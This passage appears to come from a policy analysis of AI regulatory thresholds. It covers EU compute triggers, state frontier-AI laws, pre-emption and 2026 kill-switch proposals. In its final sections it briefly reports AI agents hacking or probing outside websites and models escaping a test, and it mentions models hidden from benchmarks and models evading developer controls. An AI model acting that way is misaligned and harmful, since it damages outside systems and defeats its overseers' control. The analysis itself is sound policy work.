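The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The legal test therefore compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as they improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the definition does not refer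 to a fixed level of capability.

A firm could hardly plan around that comparison alone, because it would have to guess what its rivals will have built by the time its own model is ready. Article 51 therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds unless the firm proves otherwise.

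Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, which means a firm may have to notify before any training starts.

With its notification, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission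 accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results and the model's market reach. The stricter duties begin when the developer learns of the decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

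Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change, but neither has to vote for it.

### Duties, powers and penalties

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model has systemic risk.

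Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware with "an adequate level" of cybersecurity. These duties are mostly principles in the sense used by Schuett and colleagues, so the 10^25 threshold is much more exact than the duties it triggers. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the EU authorities have assessed as adequate. A provider that prefers its own methods must explain how they meet the law and can expect more requests for information.

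The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the start of enforcement as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, require new safeguards and have a model recalled.

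Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not require them to retrain those models where that is impossible or disproportionately costly. The legislators kept this timetable when they postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports.

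*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A developer can calculate its compute without the Commission's help, but the Commission needs staff to judge exceptions and find dangerous models below the threshold.

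### Counting to 10^25

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P includes only the active ones.

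Suppose a firm plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, 10 percent below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 1.02 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

A firm this close to the threshold needs to know what else counts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it must include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as further training after the main run and the generation of private training data. Suppose the firm used another model of the same size to generate 6 trillion tokens of training data and kept only the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × (1 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The total rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25, crossing the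 threshold, and nine-tenths of the increase comes from text the firm discarded. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, and neither does the training of a larger model that the new one learns to imitate.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that 10^25 operations cost roughly 7 million dollars. For a firm with little turnover, the maximum fine of €15 million is more than twice the cost of the compute.

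The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. The firm that calculated 9 × 10^24 may therefore actually use anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Estimates for conventional models are usually more accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. An error of this size matters only to a firm near the threshold.

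The rules for counting compute could still change. The guidelines are not binding, the Commission may revise them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Erben and colleagues regarded generating training data as closer to compiling a dataset than to training. If the Commission adopted that view, the firm in the example would fall below the threshold again. The Commission can therefore make the law stricter or milder without changing the 10^25 threshold.

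### When another firm changes the model

Many firms take another developer's model and train it further. The guidelines treat such a firm as the provider of a new model if this further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model does too, and the firm must notify the Commission even if its own training used far fewer than 10^25 operations.

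A firm could use almost 1.3 × 10^25 operations to adapt Llama 3.1 405B before taking on the duties itself. If it did not know the original compute and could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A supplier that does not disclose its compute can therefore reduce how much extra training its customers can do before the duties apply to them. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would reach the limit, but expected the number to grow.

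When the original developer keeps training a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. A model released below the threshold can cross it later through updates, so developers have to keep counting compute after release.

### What a firm can know before it trains

A firm planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows that the presumption will apply, roughly when it must notify the Commission, what kinds of duties will follow and how large a fine could be. It does not know exactly what the Commission will consider adequate compliance. A firm planning a run of 5 × 10^24 operations knows that it does not have to notify the Commission, though the Commission may still designate its model.

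Neither firm can be sure whether the threshold will change, or in which direction. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the largest training runs keep growing, so keeping the law limited to the most advanced models would require raising it. "When necessary" also leaves the timing to the Commission, much like the phrases Schrepel criticized in other digital laws.

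Under Bernanke's rule, these uncertainties affect investment differently. The possibility of a higher threshold gives a developer reason to wait only if its model would be profitable without the systemic-risk duties but not with them. If the model would be profitable even with the duties, a higher threshold could only help, so the developer has no reason to wait for it. The risk of designation gives little reason to delay, since the decision to designate a model depends largely on what the finished model can do.

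### The case for and against compute

Erben and colleagues defend compute as the best available early indicator of capability. They cite data on 231 language models, in which models trained with more compute generally predicted text better. Outsiders can check the amount of compute used against hardware records without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, the threshold also places the burden mainly on firms with large budgets. Benchmarks, by contrast, require a finished model and can miss abilities that a developer has trained the model to hide.

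Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024, recommends compute as a first filter. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and governments would base any restrictions on the results. Without a filter, every start-up would have to pay for those tests, although most of its models could not plausibly be dangerous. The number of users is a worse filter because nobody knows it until after release. For models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by reasoning for longer, the article suggests counting more kinds of compute or covering models of equivalent capability. The European system does some of both, since the guidelines count training after the main run and the Commission can designate smaller models.

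Critics reply that compute measures neither capability nor danger well. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by an AI developer with a commercial interest in such rules, points out that better data, fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without much more compute. It cites several small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B. These comparisons are limited evidence about compute because they measure size by number of parameters. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 600 million parameters took nearly twice as much compute to train as one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on far more text. The paper's main objection still holds, since more of the models below any fixed threshold will be capable as methods improve, and the harm a model can do also depends on who uses it and for what.

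The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 2026, adds that reasoning models use much of their compute after training, when they answer questions. Two equally capable models may therefore face different rules. The think tank calls the duties "a compliance tax" for developers of harmless models above the threshold. CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, objects that a single number abandons technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product is made. Erben and colleagues concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened. They also note that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. That is a serious problem for a safety law, because the worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, come from particular abilities.

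The European presumption is less vulnerable to these objections, which would be decisive against a law that banned every model above 10^25 and ignored every model below it. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses. The Center for Data Innovation, despite its criticism, praises the Act for defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But departing from the threshold to make the law more accurate also makes it less predictable, because each departure requires an official decision. The threshold's defenders also rely on the Commission to act, since Transformer's assurance that start-ups would be spared assumed that the threshold would slowly rise.

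### Pressure to raise the threshold

The threshold has not yet risen, but the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest models would be a tenth of the compute they use after about a year and a half. The European Commission seems to have expected this, since its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10^25 as an initial threshold for models that only a handful of companies were developing.

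Nobody knows exactly how many models now exceed the threshold, partly because many developers do not publish their training compute. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cites a count of more than 30 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. This secondhand figure is the best recent count, but it is weak and probably too low. Erben and colleagues had forecast between 25 and about 2,000 models for the year to August 2026. A regulator with 36 evaluators could examine 25 models with some care, but not 2,000.

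Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, the level the American states use, so that the Commission could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to relieve their own firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September.

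In February 2026, the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but gave low priority to new criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes one such criterion, a single measure of capability that would combine the results of many benchmarks. In April, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of further models to cross it within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have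 changed it by early December.

The Commission could avoid such delays by linking the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. Erben and colleagues considered this but warned that it would make planning harder, because a firm's duties would depend on what its rivals had trained. A leading laboratory could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They preferred that the threshold be reviewed twice a year, with published forecasts. Training runs usually take two to six months, so a developer could normally finish one before the rules changed. An investor in a data centre needs to look much further ahead, so a forecast that does not bind the Commission is much less useful to them.

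## California, New York and Illinois: thresholds of compute and revenue

California, New York and Illinois apply their threshold of 10^26 operations without exceptions. A developer cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is weaker than the best ones, and no agency can extend the rules to a smaller model because it looks dangerous. The three states also use the developer's revenue to determine how much it must do.

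### Where the number came from

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models trained with more computation than this had to tell the federal government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. No model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time, and the Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, the first model above the threshold according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

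California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in June 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the bill that followed, SB 53, as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

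The report's principle was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the means to check. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws, whereas Skladany wants legislators to write those laws now.

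### Two levels of duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run meant to use that much compute. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

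Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and must not punish its safety staff for reporting serious dangers. It also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

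A large developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of using its models internally.

The framework must explain how the company defines the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses a compute trigger to make companies write their own capability triggers, and a large company can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the company chooses the thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If SB 53 had covered Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, Anthropic would have had to keep the promise only until it rewrote it. This arrangement is comfortable for investors because the company controls the framework, which is the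 strictest part of the law.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this. The Illinois bill passed 52 to 5 in one chamber and 110 to 0 in the other, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

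| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Further duties of large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years; share of the regulator's costs | Yearly disclosure statement; share of the regulator's costs; yearly audit |
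| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Recommended updates | Yearly, first by January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly from January 2029 |

In all three states, these penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the statutes set no fine for this violation.

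The states' definitions also differ in a way that could affect firms that adapt other companies' models. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois definition lacks that wording, and the count for a model includes its original training. A firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model might therefore count as a frontier developer in Illinois alone. The European Union's one-third rule is clearer about how to treat such firms.

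### What New York removed

According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's legislature originally passed a different trigger, under which a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars in compute. The law also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it. A developer counted as large if it had spent more than 5 million dollars on compute for one frontier model and more than 100 million dollars on compute in total.

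When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed amendments with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models, and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also reduced the penalties.

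A developer that complies in California now has less extra work to do in New York. But the amended law lacks one advantage of the cost floor, which would have raised the effective threshold automatically as computing became cheaper, without a vote or an official's decision. At the price per operation that Erben and colleagues estimated, a run of 10^26 operations costs about 70 million dollars, which is below the floor, so the law would have applied only from about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of compute halved, that threshold would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26. However, a developer that owns its chips can dispute the cost of a training run more easily than the number of operations.

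Dropping distillation leaves a gap because a firm could train a capable model on the answers of a much larger one, stay below 10^26 operations, and have no duties under any of the three laws. The change from spending to revenue also favours well-funded start-ups. One that spends a billion dollars on compute but sells almost nothing would have been a large developer under the original New York law, but would not be one now.

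### What a growing firm faces

Suppose a firm that earned 200 million dollars in 2027 trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it nationwide in 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, so the firm is a frontier developer in all three. It must publish the short report, protect its safety staff and report incidents within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, but it does not need a framework, audit or disclosure statement.

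In 2028 the firm has revenue of $520 million. On 1 January 2029 it becomes a large frontier developer in all three states, although its model has not changed. None of the laws gives it a general grace period, so it needs a published framework immediately. New York and Illinois also forbid it to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. Only the Illinois audit requirement is delayed, as the duty to hire an auditor does not begin until 1 April 2029, 90 days after the firm first qualifies. If revenue falls to $450 million in 2029, the firm stops being a large frontier developer in 2030.

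Revenue accumulates over a year, so the firm and its investors will usually know months ahead that it will cross the revenue threshold. Takeovers are the main exception. If a company with 400 million dollars in revenue had bought control of the firm early in 2028, their combined revenue for 2027 would have been 600 million, and the heavier duties would probably have applied immediately. A minority investor without control does not add its own revenue to the total.

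Firms also have little money at stake. Training the model would cost about $140 million at Erben and colleagues' price, while a first violation costs at most $1 million. The European Union could fine the same firm at least €15 million. In the earlier investment example, the return under strict duties would be only slightly below the return under light ones, so even a firm that did not know which would apply would have little reason to wait. The state laws show that legislators can write a trigger that firms can foresee. They offer little evidence on whether such a trigger encourages investment, because the duties it activates cost too little to discourage much of it.

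### How a fixed number drifts

Epoch AI forecast how many models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It first estimated the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010. If recent trends continued, there would be about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The figures would be about 10 and 61 if investment stalled, and about 80 and 528 if it boomed.

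These figures cover only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set records, and they count a model and its further-trained variants as one. They will therefore understate the total by more as the largest training runs grow further beyond 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a similarly large number of models above the lower European threshold, between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

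Later counts of models above 10^26 are poor. Crowell & Moring wrote in mid-2026 that there were only a handful, and in August the Center for Data Innovation was still relying on Epoch AI's 2025 projection. A handful would be closer to the stalled scenario than to the central one. But the law firm does not list the models, and undisclosed training runs could make the true number much higher.

The revenue test softens the effect of this growth. If ten companies above the revenue threshold release 200 models above the compute threshold, only ten companies need a framework, though each framework may have to cover many models. But the revenue threshold will also fall in real terms, because none of the laws adjusts the $500 million for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, it will be worth about $372 million in today's dollars after ten years.

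The threshold can also become too high as training methods improve. California's legislators expected this, and found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Passing that legislation would involve the delay that triggers were supposed to avoid.

### Who may change the number

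California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Predictability is therefore one of the statute's criteria for changing the threshold. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists these yearly recommendations under the heading "Responsiveness".

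But the legislature may ignore the advice, which is the weakness Schrepel found in the European Union's digital laws. Recommendations published in California in November 2026 change nothing until legislators act on them. New York and Illinois ask for even less. They require a yearly report with any "recommended updates" but set no criteria for making them.

A legislature can instead let an agency change the threshold by rule, as the European Union does. New York has taken a small step in this direction. A new office in its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider requiring further reports and publications, but the Act does not expressly let the office change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A New York developer can therefore be fairly sure whether the Act covers it, but less sure what it will have to report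 in five years.

A formula could change the threshold without a vote or a new rule. The simplest would raise it on a published schedule. Suppose a law started at 10^26 and rose 4.6-fold a year, the growth in training compute that Epoch AI's central forecast assumes. After five years the threshold would be about 2 × 10^29, which investors could calculate on the first day. But if the largest training run also started at 10^26 and grew only threefold a year, it would reach 2.4 × 10^28. The threshold would then be more than eight times the largest run, and the law would cover no models. Linking the threshold to actual training runs, which Erben and colleagues advised against, would avoid this error.

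Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, tried to make official updates less alarming to firms. The two, who are affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in a personal capacity, called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because any fixed threshold will become obsolete. They saw three obstacles to updating: firms fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and state agencies may lack the expertise.

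To limit surprises, they propose reviews at predictable intervals, with a set procedure, adequate notice and a chance for outsiders to comment. They also propose a purpose clause that prevents overreach by limiting what an update may do. For example, the clause could allow the agency to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. The legislature would choose a competent agency and give it the staff and data it needs.

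California has adopted the fixed timetable and the list of criteria, but gave no one the power to act on the result. Of the proposals, limits on each update would probably help investors most. If an agency could at most halve or double the threshold at each yearly review, a firm could calculate the worst case over the life of a data centre. But Arnold and Bernardo also want the agency to be able to change the threshold quickly between reviews when necessary. That would help if a new training method suddenly made small models dangerous, but it would also bring back some of the uncertainty that the timetable removed.

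### Congress could remove the trigger

Federal law can also remove a state trigger, because under the American constitution a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits SB 53's purposes. Illinois has prepared for partial federal action too, since a developer can satisfy its Act by following an equivalent federal standard that also requires independent audits.

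President Trump has pressed for pre-emption, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that he issued an order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the administration failed to get pre-emption into two pieces of legislation in 2025.

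Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, days after Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Large frontier developers would have to write risk plans before releasing new models and report critical safety incidents to a federal centre. The draft uses California's definition of a frontier model, so the 10^26 threshold would have carried over into the federal statute.

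What the pre-emption covered was less clear. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes a ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, with an exception for rules on their deployment and use. SB 53 regulates both development, through a framework, and deployment, through a release report, so a developer could not have been sure which part of the law would remain in force. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

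Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would change the trigger by tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, according to a statement from Obernolte's office. The growing firm in the example might then face federal duties while its revenue was still 200 million dollars, if its research budget was large enough.

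The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The word "new" may leave the three existing state laws in place. But the bill would probably stop states from tightening their triggers, because lowering a compute threshold would place obligations on developers that had none before.

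The bill also has a discretionary trigger far more powerful than anything in the state laws. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict it by emergency order, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary, a final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed.

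Under Bernanke's rule, the chance that Congress will pre-empt state duties gives a developer no reason to delay a model, because pre-emption would be good news. The chance of emergency orders does give it a reason to delay, if it expects Congress to decide soon. Pre-emption matters more for spending on compliance. A firm that hires auditors and builds a reporting system for Illinois cannot recover the money if a federal law makes them unnecessary, so it has a reason to put off that work until the deadline is close. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, just as the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

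## Proposals of 2026 to halt or cap dangerous AI development

The three state laws cost developers so little that an investor could almost ignore them, but an order to switch off a model stops its revenue while the bills for chips and electricity continue. This happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when American export controls forced it to halt access to two of its most advanced models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) dates the halt to 12 June and the return of access to 1 July. Officials made the decision in a rush of phone calls with the company's executives, according to a Politico report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). None of the AI laws described so far named a condition for such a halt, so an investor could not have looked one up a year earlier.

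That summer, leading laboratories disclosed that their AI agents had hacked or probed outside websites. Members of Congress, California officials and Anthropic then proposed laws that would let a government stop a model or limit how developers build the next one.

### Capability, imminent harm and use

A trigger for a halt can depend on what a model can do, how close it is to causing harm, or how a laboratory uses it. For example, OpenAI released Astra with safeguards although the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A law that allows a halt whenever a model can cause a catastrophe might have stopped that release. A law that allows a halt only when harm is imminent probably would not have, since officials would have had to show that a catastrophe was about to happen despite the safeguards. Under a law based on how the laboratory uses the model, the hacking tests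 would be irrelevant, and officials would ask whether OpenAI was letting Astra design or train its successor.

A limit on use may be the easiest for investors to plan around, because a firm decides how to use its own models. A limit on capability is harder to plan around, because a firm learns what a model can do only after paying to build it. The timing of imminent harm is even harder to predict, because it also depends on attackers and on who has access to the model, but such emergencies should be rare.

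| Proposal (2026) | Trigger | Who would decide | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Capability | Secretary of Homeland Security | By emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Imminent harm | Secretary of Commerce | On a preliminary finding |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Imminent harm | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | After an evaluation and a court case |
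| California's recommendations (November) | An emergency; self-improving AI | The state | Immediately in an emergency |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (December) | Use inside the laboratory | California's emergency services office | Limits reviewed every quarter |

### Who has to prove the danger

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine the laboratories periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

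A firm could have read the two figures a year earlier in SB 53, where they define the catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for. It could not have known that Anthropic would propose them as the condition for a halt. Even with these figures, the judge must still decide how likely the harm has to be, because "foreseeable" and "imminent" don't specify a probability. Suppose a model earns 10 million dollars a day, so that a 45-day halt costs 450 million. If the halt would certainly prevent harm of 1 billion dollars, it is worth its cost when the chance of that harm exceeds 45 percent. For harm of 100 billion, the chance only has to exceed 0.45 percent.

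The procedure suits a model that is awaiting release. It would be far too slow for one already attacking outside systems.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order would last about 45 days. The model could be offline while the developer argued against the order, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep it available while the government argued its case.

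The Act's daily civil penalty for defying an order might not deter a developer whose model earns more than that each day. Wilful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison, which revenue cannot offset.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft for making dangerous models harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected to the lack of standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would let laboratories pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

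TechCrunch complained that the listed risks were remote from the hacking by AI agents that had worried the industry. That is only partly fair, since the list includes cyberattacks and escaped models. The level of harm required is the greater obstacle. Politico noted that none of the summer's reported incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could still have argued that one of them had nearly caused that much harm, but they would have had to convince a judge.

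Anthropic called the policies "sensible" and said it had advocated them since June. After the criticism, it promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, because the wording was "not precise enough". The draft would also forbid any other federal agency or officer to suspend a model. If that provision covers export controls, another halt like the one in June would need a judge's approval. The draft would protect investors from sudden political decisions, but no other federal agency could act if the Commerce Department hesitated.

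The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A developer could probably challenge the order under general administrative law, but only after receiving it. Read literally, "can cause catastrophic harm" covers a model that is able to cause a catastrophe even if nobody is about to use it that way. Investors would therefore have to guess how often the Secretary would use a power that might apply to every leading model.

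The bill also requires developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This duty is easier to budget for, and firms have good reason to build such controls anyway. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test (Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A year earlier, a firm might have known the idea mainly from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

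### California returns to the kill switch

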